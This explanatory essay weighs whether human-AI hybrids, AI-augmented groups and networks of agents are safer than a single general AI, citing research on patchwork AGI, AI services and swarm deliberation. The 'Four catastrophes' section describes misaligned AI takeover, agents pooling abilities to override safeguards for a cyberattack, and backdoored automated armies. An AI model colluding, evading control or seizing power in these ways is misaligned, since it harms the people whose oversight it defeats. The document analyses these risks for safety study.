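# Are human-AI hybrids and AI-augmented groups a safer path than a single general AI?

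## What is being compared, and what would count as safer?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do any cognitive task people routinely do. Superintelligence is a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, whether it is one machine or a collective. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build general AI in the coming decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind survey of how AI might develop after general AI is built.

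AI safety researchers have mostly pictured a single machine. Their central concern is alignment, the degree to which a system's aims and actions match the interests of the people it should serve. The usual techniques for improving alignment assume that one developer has a powerful model and can test it, correct it and decide when to release it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that general capability might instead first emerge from a group of narrower systems, with no developer having that control over the whole. Some people would welcome a version of this in which capability is spread across many people and AI systems that think and act together, so that several centres of power limit one another. Whether that would be safer depends on how the people and machines are arranged and which disaster one fears.

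### Where the contrast comes from

The idea of a single ultraintelligent machine goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) started from the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

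Nearly three decades later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes as Intelligence Amplification and thought they were probably easier than pure AI, since human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of one human and one computer, and he wanted office networks that would make a team more effective than its members.

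Vinge had hoped to find a safer path this way, but he admitted that he had not. One of his informal reviewers objected that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, so a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than an amplified human. He also remarked that the team software, in a political setting, would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules. He offered no evidence for any of this, but in each case the danger comes from people and could arise without a misaligned machine.

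The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the later vocabulary. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would each be a singleton. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasted this with a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, calls the two outcomes unipolar and multipolar. One agent holds decisive power in a unipolar outcome and several do in a multipolar one, whether the agents are states, companies or machines.

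The 2014 book also divided superintelligence into three kinds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book's third chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence does things that humans cannot do in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. It does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts. According to Bostrom, each kind could eventually produce the others. If he is right, a society that starts with collective superintelligence could still end up with the other kinds.

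### Five configurations

A single general AI would be one model, run by one operator, that does everything a firm's accountants, programmers and planners do now.

In a human-AI hybrid, people and AI jointly form the agent, so nobody can attribute its decisions to either alone. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic program might pass a difficult case back and forth until no one could say whose diagnosis it is. A person with a spell-checker is not a hybrid in this strict sense. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), proponents of hybrid intelligence waver between treating the AI as a tool that extends a person's plans and as an agent in its own right. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use the broader category of "centaurs", composite actors that may be one human directing many AI agents, one AI serving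 many humans, or many of both in shifting combinations. These forms differ a good deal in who is in charge.

A human-AI combination shows augmentation if it does better than the human alone, and synergy if it also does better than the AI alone. If the doctor with the program does better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone, that is augmentation without synergy. Genewein and colleagues considered but rejected a definition of superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same with or without a large group of humans. That definition would itself nearly rule out synergy with a superintelligence.

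An AI-augmented group is a group of people who use AI for part of their deliberation, forecasting or coordination but make the decisions themselves. For example, a town council might use AI to summarise two thousand letters about a new road and forecast its traffic before voting.

Another arrangement is a network of AI agents in which people only request the work and read the result. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report, where one agent splits up the job, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs the analysis, and the first writes the report. Such a network would be a patchwork AGI if it could do everything that people routinely do, even though no agent in it was general on its own.

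The last configuration is a world of rival AIs and users, in which companies, states and individuals each have AI systems working for them. A small version is an online marketplace where every seller uses a pricing agent and every buyer uses a bargaining agent.

Three questions separate these arrangements. How many centres of power are there? Who sets the goals? Can people stop the system?

| Configuration | Centres of power | Who sets the goals | Can people stop it? |
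|---|---|---|---|
| Single general AI | One | Its operator, or the system itself once control fails | Only while the operator keeps control |
| Human-AI hybrid | One per hybrid, perhaps many in a society | Person and AI together | Yes, if the person can still judge and work without the AI |
| AI-augmented group | One group, with power divided among members | The members | Yes, by their own decision |
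| Network of AI agents, people at its edges | From one owner to no clear centre | The owner, a coordinating agent, or nobody | Each agent perhaps, the whole perhaps not |
| Many rival AIs and users | Many | Each owner for its own systems | No single switch, though rivals may stop one another |

The entries describe typical cases, and the last column is the least certain. Many small systems may be no easier to stop than one large one. In the "ecosystem scenario" of Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), no agent gets far enough ahead to dominate, but the agents come to depend on one another and people come to depend on them. Because of this dependence, nobody can shut down the whole system, just as nobody can shut down the Internet or the power grid.

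### Distributed does not mean human-led

A system can spread capability out without keeping humans in charge, or do the reverse. People who favour the plural route often speak as though the two were the same thing.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a patchwork in which AI agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and outsource only narrow or physical tasks to human experts. Such a network might look like a hybrid from outside because it is distributed and includes people, but those people have little or no say over its direction.

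Conversely, one company can run a million agents. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, and Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. The number of machines is therefore a poor measure of how power is divided. The important number is how many parties could refuse an instruction or stop somebody else from carrying one out.

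Even that count can mislead. Tomašev and colleagues note that digital agents may be copies of one base model, which they list as an advantage because it reduces misalignment within the collective. But it also exposes the collective to correlated failure, in which several systems fail together from a shared cause, such as the same training data or base model. Ten rival firms whose agents all share one flaw get much less protection from one another than ten firms whose agents have different flaws.

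A group can have a purpose without a person in charge. A group agent is a collective, such as a firm, that acts on aims that may differ from those of every member. Tomašev and colleagues expect that AI agents could form group agents too. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats it as a key safety problem that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from those of any system in it.

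Plurality therefore helps only where it produces restraint, and a world with many rival AI systems may still have very few checks. In a balance of power, no party can overpower the rest because the others could stop it. A check is more specific. It is one body's power to inspect, block or reverse what another body does. Evans and colleagues give the example of a labour department whose AI audits a corporation's hiring algorithm for unequal effects on different groups.

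Present development doesn't cleanly match any of the five. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that hybrid groups are becoming more common, but *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) describes the studies of them so far as mostly small and short. The frontier looks most like a handful of rival companies, each able to run AI work in bulk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counted five companies in control of the foundation models that most applications rely on, and Genewein and colleagues' list of 2026 results includes a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI.

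### Four catastrophes

A fair comparison has to hold capability roughly fixed. A committee with a chatbot is harmless compared with a superintelligence simply because it is far less capable. The useful question is which path makes a catastrophe less likely at a given level of capability, and there are at least four catastrophes to consider.

**Takeover by a misaligned AI** means that a system, or a collective of systems, gains decisive power and uses it against human interests. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states that race to superintelligence risk losing control of it, and the AI might then become the ruler. Takahashi defines a decisive advantage as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by every opponent. Capable opponents make this advantage harder to gain, provided they actually oppose the takeover, but agents may also work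 together. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* cites earlier work on how a group of agents might pool individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

**Seizure of power by a few people using AI.** In this case the AI may do exactly what its operators tell it, so better technical control over AI does not help if the wrong people hold it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several routes, of which the military one is the starkest. A human army can refuse to take part in a coup, but an automated army might obey whoever gained control of it through political subversion, a backdoor, an insider's hidden instructions or a cyberattack. A group outside the state might also build a new automated army from scratch. In the economic route, a country or company turns a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance.

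**War or accident among many actors.** War and accidents can happen even if no actor is winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* connects the risk of war with an old observation in international relations, going back to Thucydides, that uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power can cause war. Rapid progress in AI could make governments unsure of the balance of power and afraid that a rival will overtake them, while automated warfare makes a crisis harder to manage. Accidents can happen without hostility, since AI agents under competitive pressure may each act rationally and still exhaust a resource they all need, an example that also appears in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

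**Slow loss of human influence.** In this scenario, people hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back. There is no attack and no specific date when control is lost. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* models human-AI interaction as path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices about what to delegate shape later options. Predictions of such a loss are hard to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The same standard should apply to predictions about widely distributed AI, since the paper considers neither concentration nor wide distribution automatically safe.

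A path may do well on one of these risks and badly on another. A hybrid that keeps a competent person in every decision offers some protection against a misaligned machine but none against that person's ambition. Having many rivals makes it harder for any one of them to seize everything, but it preserves the conditions for an arms race, which a single authority could end. Adding up the four risks isn't enough to compare paths, because people could recover from some losses more fully than others. Survivors of a war may be able to rebuild their institutions. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, and if it were a bad one, no other society would be left to intervene or to flee to.

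Safety depends on how an outcome is reached as well as on the outcome itself. Bostrom warned that trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have significant power could be harmful and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one could be too in some situations.

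## How could people and AI systems together form one highly capable agent?

A highly capable system can be made up of many less capable parts. A large hospital can treat thousands of diseases, though no single doctor there could, because the staff divide the work and know whom to ask. Proposals for combining people with AI extend this idea to machines. They differ on what the parts should be, who decides which part acts next, and whether the parts need to include people.

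### Services and tools

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues against the single agent and proposes comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of AI systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A service is any task that somebody wants done, such as translating a letter or searching the internet. Together the services would eventually cover everything people want from a general AI, without any single system having to be general.

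*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a small example of a chain of services, in which the output of one is used as input to another. One service supplies a model of the world, another plans and a third makes decisions. Each has a short-term goal and limited resources, but together they can be very competent.

The collection gets its generality from services that build other services. If a client wanted something that no existing service does, development services would interpret the request, suggest a design, ask the client for clarification, build and test the new system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler argued that this could lead to superintelligence. If AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will gradually automate AI research too, and each advance will speed up the next. This is the feedback Good described in 1966, except that it runs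 through a whole industry of tools and no machine has to rewrite itself.

Translation was his example of why this might be safer. A superb AI translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only for translating. Much of the fear about superintelligence concerns agents with open-ended goals, which have a reason to protect themselves and gather resources because both help with almost any long-term aim. A program that finishes when it outputs the last line has no such reason, even if it has broad knowledge. People also keep changing on the job, whereas developers can stop an AI system from learning after release, so customers run the same version that the developers tested.

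People in this scheme still guide the development of applications and make the strategic decisions. Drexler expected competition in markets and on battlefields to push people to hand over tactical control to AI systems, because reaction time counts there. He saw much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice.

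Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, doubted that the scheme could be both safe and competitive. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Many complex tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays.

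He accepted modules, but thought that requiring people to specify, or at least understand, what each one does and how it connects to the others would make a system perform worse, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to outperform those with parts designed by people. If many services need the same mental faculties, merging them will also be more efficient. Developers have mostly built merged systems so far. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) describe an industry that organises its research, benchmarks and marketing around single general-purpose models.

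Ngo also disputed the point about strategy. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's implementation of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The narrow systems then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Even without such a merger, a person or a system has to combine the services for each new task. An AI that did this well would need to know a lot about the world and plan far ahead, so it would closely resemble the agent the scheme was supposed to avoid.

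The two were closer on safety than this suggests. Ngo thought that if both kinds of superintelligence existed, the one made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but he expected unified agents to overtake it eventually. If he is right, the safer design will lose in open competition unless somebody protects it.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He wants governments to allow systems that lack the full combination. One system might be highly intelligent but narrow, another general but dependent on constant human oversight, and a third autonomous within a small domain. Highly intelligent narrow systems already exist. *AI as IA* (2025) cites Deep Blue, which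 beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, as examples of what Bostrom called domain-specific superintelligence.

In Aguirre's scheme, the tools provide the capability and a person supplies whatever they lack, usually the choice of goal and the decision to go ahead. He thinks a machine that combined all of these could replace a person entirely. If a tool lacks any of them, the person still has something to do and so stays in charge.

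Aguirre expects people to combine AI tools into sophisticated systems under human oversight. But *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that a system of tools could acquire the properties of an agent even if every component were a specialised tool. The review also reports a worry, shared by Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, that competing organisations will be too tempted to give their tools more general abilities, since each additional task they give the AI makes it more useful.

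Aguirre doesn't expect the market to resist that temptation. He wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and exemptions from that liability for developers of more limited systems. Drexler thought the incentive to build risky self-transforming agents would be remarkably small, because services could do the same work. Aguirre sees the largest technology companies racing to build autonomous general AI because it could replace workers outright. If he is right about the incentives, tools are a safer path only as long as governments can enforce the limits.

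### Networks that assemble themselves

Drexler and Aguirre both describe something people would build on purpose, while the patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues concerns general capability that nobody set out to build.

In the financial-report example, one agent can search, another specialises in reading documents and a third can run code, so together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. If agents combined their skills like this across enough fields, finding one another and passing work along, the network as a whole might count as general.

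Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason to expect this. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialist model might still be slightly cheaper. Agents also specialise because of their scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and a fixed way of working. Scaffolding built for one field tends to make an agent better in that field and worse in others. With many specialists available, much progress would come from better routers, programs that send each task to a suitable agent.

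The agents also need a common way to communicate, which developers have begun to standardise through protocols such as Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as the agents' individual skills for general capability to emerge. The agents may not need a central coordinator, because an agent that lacks a skill could find another that has it and borrow the skill, or buy it in a market.

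This makes the timing hard to predict. While deploying and connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If standards cut that cost to almost nothing, the network could grow complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. A better coordinating program could also suddenly make a set of existing agents much more capable. Since there may be no clear moment when a patchwork arrives, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that teams of agents can do, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable, tightly connected groups form within the network.

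The patchwork hypothesis is a warning about distributed AI. Its proponents do not expect a patchwork to be safe by default, so they propose several layers of safeguards. They also describe a mature version in which people mainly orchestrate the agents and verify their work, but the mechanism does not guarantee this version because agents can do both jobs too.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for deliberately building a society of specialist models. Such a society could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI if it covered enough domains, resolved conflicts among its specialists and transferred structured information between them. Resolving conflicts looks the hardest. If a medical model and an economic model give conflicting recommendations about a vaccination programme, whatever resolves the conflict must have a good deal of knowledge about both fields,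 and Ngo's objection to the coordinating service applies again.

Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the specialists are copies of one generalist model given different prompts. The efficiency gains then come mostly from running many copies at once. The researchers don't know whether this will continue. If it does, a network with a hundred named roles may run on a single model, and so be exposed to correlated failure.

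### Societies of minds, with and without people

The proposals so far treat collective organisation as one of several ways to get a capable system. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. In their account, each earlier leap came from a new social unit rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of the social group rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, so no individual had to reconstruct it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored some of this intelligence in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

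They expect the next leap to come from centaurs, the mixed human and AI actors of the previous section, with eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part, let the copies make further copies where they got stuck, and merge the results. The authors' case for safety rests on institutions in which people and AIs hold defined roles and check one another.

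Some of their evidence comes from inside AI models. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others examined reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They found that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B resembled a debate, in which claims from several perspectives were questioned, checked and reconciled, and that longer reasoning alone did not explain the models' improvement. After experiments that primed and amplified this conversational style, the researchers concluded that it caused the models' advantage on hard problems. Evans and colleagues add that rewarding a base model only for accuracy makes these debates more common.

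This is good evidence that argument between perspectives helps with reasoning, but little evidence that people have to take part, since the whole "society of thought" ran inside one machine. The historical argument has a similar gap, because groups of humans outperformed individual humans at a time when only humans could be members.

Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers, want diverse teams of AI agents instead of a single superintelligent researcher, for reasons they draw from the history and philosophy of science. Members who think differently search more of the possible solutions and keep unpopular ideas alive. For decades most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept looking, and bacteria turned out to be the cause. A group can also have both cautious and reckless members, while a single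 researcher would struggle to be both.

Singer and Garzino Demo think these advantages are at least as strong for AI agents as for people, that AI agents face fewer of the drawbacks of working in groups, and that the mechanisms don't depend on specifically human features. The mechanisms do depend on differences between the members. People might supply useful differences because they learn from physical and life experience, not only from text. But a developer could also get differences by training several models differently, and would not have to wait for people to read the output.

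Genewein and colleagues take this furthest by describing how a collective of AGIs could become superintelligent. They start from an AGI about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. To call a system superintelligent, they require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

The remaining steps are mostly organisational. An operator can copy a digital system exactly, including its memory. Some copies can become specialists by replaying large amounts of relevant experience, and the operator can run as many of each kind as the work requires. Similar copies can also share the raw adjustments they make while learning, which people cannot do. The collective might coordinate through auctions and prices or through a central planner. An AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk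 to everyone, whereas human organisations need layers of managers because their chief executives cannot.

The number of AI instances could grow very quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together, these multiply what they call effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. After ten years at that rate, effective compute would be 10 billion times greater, so for each instance that can run today, there could be more instances than there are people alive. They find it hard to deny that billions of faster instances would be a superintelligence, even if none were more intelligent than a person.

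This is seriously uncertain. The growth may stop well before then, larger groups spend more effort on coordination, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether a collective of near-identical language models gains anything from being a group beyond the capacity to do more work. Even so, a collective route to superintelligence may need no people, because every part of the collective is an AI agent. A leading example is a fully automated corporation.

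AI systems that learn mainly from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues doubt, for example, that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would arrive at general relativity. If this limit is real, people could remain the source of new concepts. But Genewein and colleagues add that a collective might still become superintelligent under this limit, and new training methods might remove it.

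They also point out that people are needed to use a superintelligence for things that people find worthwhile. But that makes people its customers, and customers do not usually help run a company. Someone convinced that superintelligence will be collective therefore has no reason to expect the collective to include people, unless its builders deliberately include them.

### Keeping people in the work

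Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, two researchers at Meta, want to combine people and AI in the research that produces the next AI, where they think it matters most. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they oppose the goal of AI that improves itself with no human involved and propose that developers build AI specifically to do research with people.

People and AI systems would carry out the whole research cycle together. They would choose a problem, agree on how to measure success, propose methods, design and run experiments, and work out what went wrong. The AI might examine thousands of failures while the researchers decide which ones raise new questions. They would also jointly develop safety methods and the written principles that govern a model's behaviour. Both should get better at this over time, which is why Weston and Foerster call the goal "co-superintelligence".

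Weston and Foerster want benchmarks that measure how well models collaborate on research, and training data to improve that skill. Developers worked hard on coding and got models that code well. Today's models collaborate on research mostly as a by-product of general progress, and Weston and Foerster think they would do it much better if developers worked on it directly.

They claim that this would be both faster and safer than self-improvement. Major advances in AI have often combined a new source of data with a new method, such as the image collection ImageNet with the neural network AlexNet, and researchers found these combinations only after many failed attempts. People and AI are currently good at different things, so together they should find the next combination sooner. People who take part in the research can also see where it is going and change its direction. An autonomous system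 with the goal of "solving AI" might do so in a way that ignored human needs.

The argument about steering is plausible, but the argument about speed is weaker. Weston and Foerster's position paper has no experiment comparing joint research with autonomous research, and their own predictions undermine the argument. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more dimensions, and they expect success to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement would then lead to the same outcome as self-improvement, though people would have more opportunities to influence the result along the way.

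In issue 437 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the paper's goal sensible but possibly hard to achieve. He thought that automated AI research was likely to arrive soon, asked whether the researchers were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answered "Perhaps". This was more a remark than an argument, but the paper's own concessions support his doubt, because a laboratory that includes people to speed up its research will drop them when they start to slow it down.

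Weston and Foerster hope that people will always be a necessary part of decisions. Once AI has overtaken people, a laboratory would need some other reason to keep them involved, such as a law or a willingness to accept slower progress in return for control. Even a temporary stage of joint research could be valuable. If it produced good alignment methods before people dropped out, developers could build those methods into later systems.

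A more radical way to keep people involved is to connect the brain directly to a computer. Vinge's 1993 list of routes to superhuman intelligence includes close human-computer interfaces, and this is the extreme case. The brain and computer would exchange information without speech, screens or typing. Any gain in capability would come from making communication between them faster and easier. The hope for safety is that human judgement would be part of the mind that acts, whereas at present people supervise AI systems from outside.

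But communication is only one of the differences between people and machines. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that grow with more computing power, including faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory and the ability to make exact copies. A faster link between a person and a machine improves the person's input and output, but it doesn't make the brain think faster, expand its working memory or make it possible to copy the person.

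Suppose a person and an AI system take an hour to complete a joint task, with 40 minutes spent on the person's thinking, 15 on communication between the two, and 5 on the machine's computing. If communication were instant, the task would take 45 minutes. If the computing were instant too, it would take 40 minutes, and no further improvement in the link or the machine would help.

The link would help more where communication takes up most of the time, perhaps when one person has to follow the work of hundreds of agents. It might also change how people think, for better or worse, in ways that this model leaves out. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they can take in and express much less than they can process. Part of what a person contributes may therefore depend on the narrow channel that the link would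 remove. A channel into the brain would also give a misaligned system more direct influence over the judgement that is supposed to restrain it.

In the example, the pair can get below 40 minutes only if the person leaves more of the thinking to the machine. A competitor willing to do that will finish first.

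## Does putting AI into a group of people make the group's judgement better?

A group of people will usually be slower than a machine, so the case for keeping the group depends mostly on how well it judges. Thomas W. Malone, a management professor at MIT, argued for AI-augmented groups in *Superminds* (2018), a book about people and computers thinking together. Groups of people already do most things, so he preferred to ask where a computer would be useful as a member of the group. He noticed that people tend instead to imagine computers doing most things alone, with "humans in the loop" wherever human help is still needed.

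Malone expected people to supply the general intelligence and machines to supply specialised skills. AI has become much more general since then, which weakens that reason for including people. A group can also do better than its members for other reasons, which applied long before AI existed.

### Why groups can beat their members

Some people guess too high and others too low, so combining their guesses cancels much of the error. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that 787 people had guessed the weight of an ox at a livestock fair, and that the median guess was far more accurate than the great majority of individual guesses.

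An identity, often called the diversity prediction theorem, gives the exact size of this effect. It measures error as the squared distance from the truth and takes the group's estimate to be the average of its members' estimates:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average. The identity holds because each member's error equals the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. After squaring and averaging, the first difference gives the variance and the second gives the group's error. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero.

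Suppose the truth is 50 and three people estimate 40, 55 and 70. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The group's estimate is the average of the three, 55. The individual estimates differ from it by 15, 0 and 15, so their variance is 150. The group's squared error is therefore 175 minus 150, or 25. Now suppose all three consult the same AI and revise their estimates to 56, 58 and 60.

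| | Estimates | Average individual error | Variance | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI advice | 40, 55, 70 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| After shared AI advice | 56, 58, 60 | about 67 | about 3 | 64 |

The average member has become much more accurate, but the group has become less accurate. Advice of about 58.5 would have this effect if everyone moved 87% of the way towards it. An adviser with that estimate has a squared error of about 72, which is much better than the average member's was at first, but it still makes the group less accurate because the group was already within 5 of the truth. When people rely this heavily on one adviser, it has to be about as accurate as the whole group to avoid making the group worse, which is much harder than being more accurate than the average member.

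Disagreement isn't valuable in itself. Someone who guesses wildly increases the variance but also the average individual error, and the group's estimate may end up worse. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everybody shares. If all three people overestimate by 10, the group's average will be 10 too high as well.

Members also know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member receives different facts about the options and the group has to choose one. According to *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups typically fail to share everything they know because doing so takes time and effort.

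AI can help a group make a better decision without knowing the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three people chose which candidate to hire. With a language model as facilitator, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. The model had seen neither the candidates' ratings nor the correct choice, so it must have helped by changing how people talked to one another. The researchers think the groups may have done better because they shared and processed information better, but they haven't shown this. Earlier work had found that AI facilitators could get groups to share more facts without reliably improving their decisions.

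Groups can also divide the work. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of DNA, where Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data narrowed down the possible structures, and James Watson and Francis Crick used different theoretical tools to work out the double helix from that data. A group can lose this advantage if everyone hears every early result and settles on whatever looked promising first, so Singer and Garzino Demo favour splitting the group into clusters that work partly on their own.

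### Conversational swarms

Louis Rosenberg, a technologist who has worked on AI and virtual reality, wants to bring these advantages to groups of thousands. He founded and runs Unanimous AI, which sells the method, and he and his colleagues ran the experiments on it. In a VentureBeat article, he presents "collective superintelligence" as a safer path than a superintelligent machine. The system would consist of people connected by AI, so he expects human values to be part of it at every level.

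Conversation works best among four to seven people. In a larger group, each person gets less time to speak, and the discussion turns into a series of monologues. Rosenberg's software therefore splits a large group into small rooms and puts an AI agent in each one. The agent picks out the main points of its room's discussion and passes them to agents in other rooms, which bring them into the conversation there. This way, a good argument can spread through the whole group even though each person talks to only a few others. Fish schools, in which each fish reacts only to its neighbours, inspired the design. The software also estimates how strongly people support each option and uses these estimates to determine the group's answer.

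Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, tested the method on a photograph of a jar of 659 gumballs. The same 241 people estimated the number in an ordinary survey and in a four-minute discussion spread over 47 rooms. The average person was off by 361 gumballs, GPT-4 by 279, the mean of the survey answers by 163, and the discussion's estimate by 82. With so many people, individual errors should mostly have cancelled out, so the survey's remaining error was probably a bias that most of them shared. Argument might correct a shared bias, which averaging cannot do. But one jar is very little evidence, and the researchers tested whether the gain was statistically significant only in comparison with the average individual.

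In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave groups of about 35 people an IQ test made up of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver completes a visual pattern. With four minutes for each puzzle, the groups got 80.5% right, while people who took the test alone averaged 45.7%. The gap was wider on the harder half of the test, where groups got 70.1% right and individuals 29.5%.

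The groups scored 1.87 standard deviations above the individual mean, which the researchers converted to an IQ of 128, using a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An individual in their sample with the same score would get the same IQ, so the figure is little evidence of how the groups would do on other kinds of problems.

They also simulated a vote by sorting the individual answers into small random groups and taking the most popular choice, which gave 64.1%. The discussion clearly did better, but they didn't compare it with people talking in small rooms without AI agents. Ordinary conversation might account for much of the gain, because one person who spots the pattern in a visual puzzle can point it out to the others.

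The results on sport are more modest. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 people picked fantasy football players for 11 weeks and did better than 66% of the people who had filled in a survey. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026), groups of similar size forecast 50 NBA games against the bookmakers' point spread, where guessing should be right half the time. They got 31 games right (62%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

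When the researchers dropped the 12 forecasts with the slowest conversation, accuracy rose to 68%. On the remaining games the groups also beat the prediction market Polymarket, though the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p=0.062). *New Study*, Unanimous AI's promotional post about the paper, claims in its headline that the company's teams outperform prediction markets, but the evidence for that is thin.

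A later experiment from the company comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked teams of four or five baseball fans to forecast 34 games. On each question, half the teams had a "scouting agent" that followed the chat, searched the internet for facts the team lacked and brought them up at a suitable moment. The researchers switched the agent between teams after every question so they could account for differences in the difficulty of the games and the teams' knowledge of baseball.

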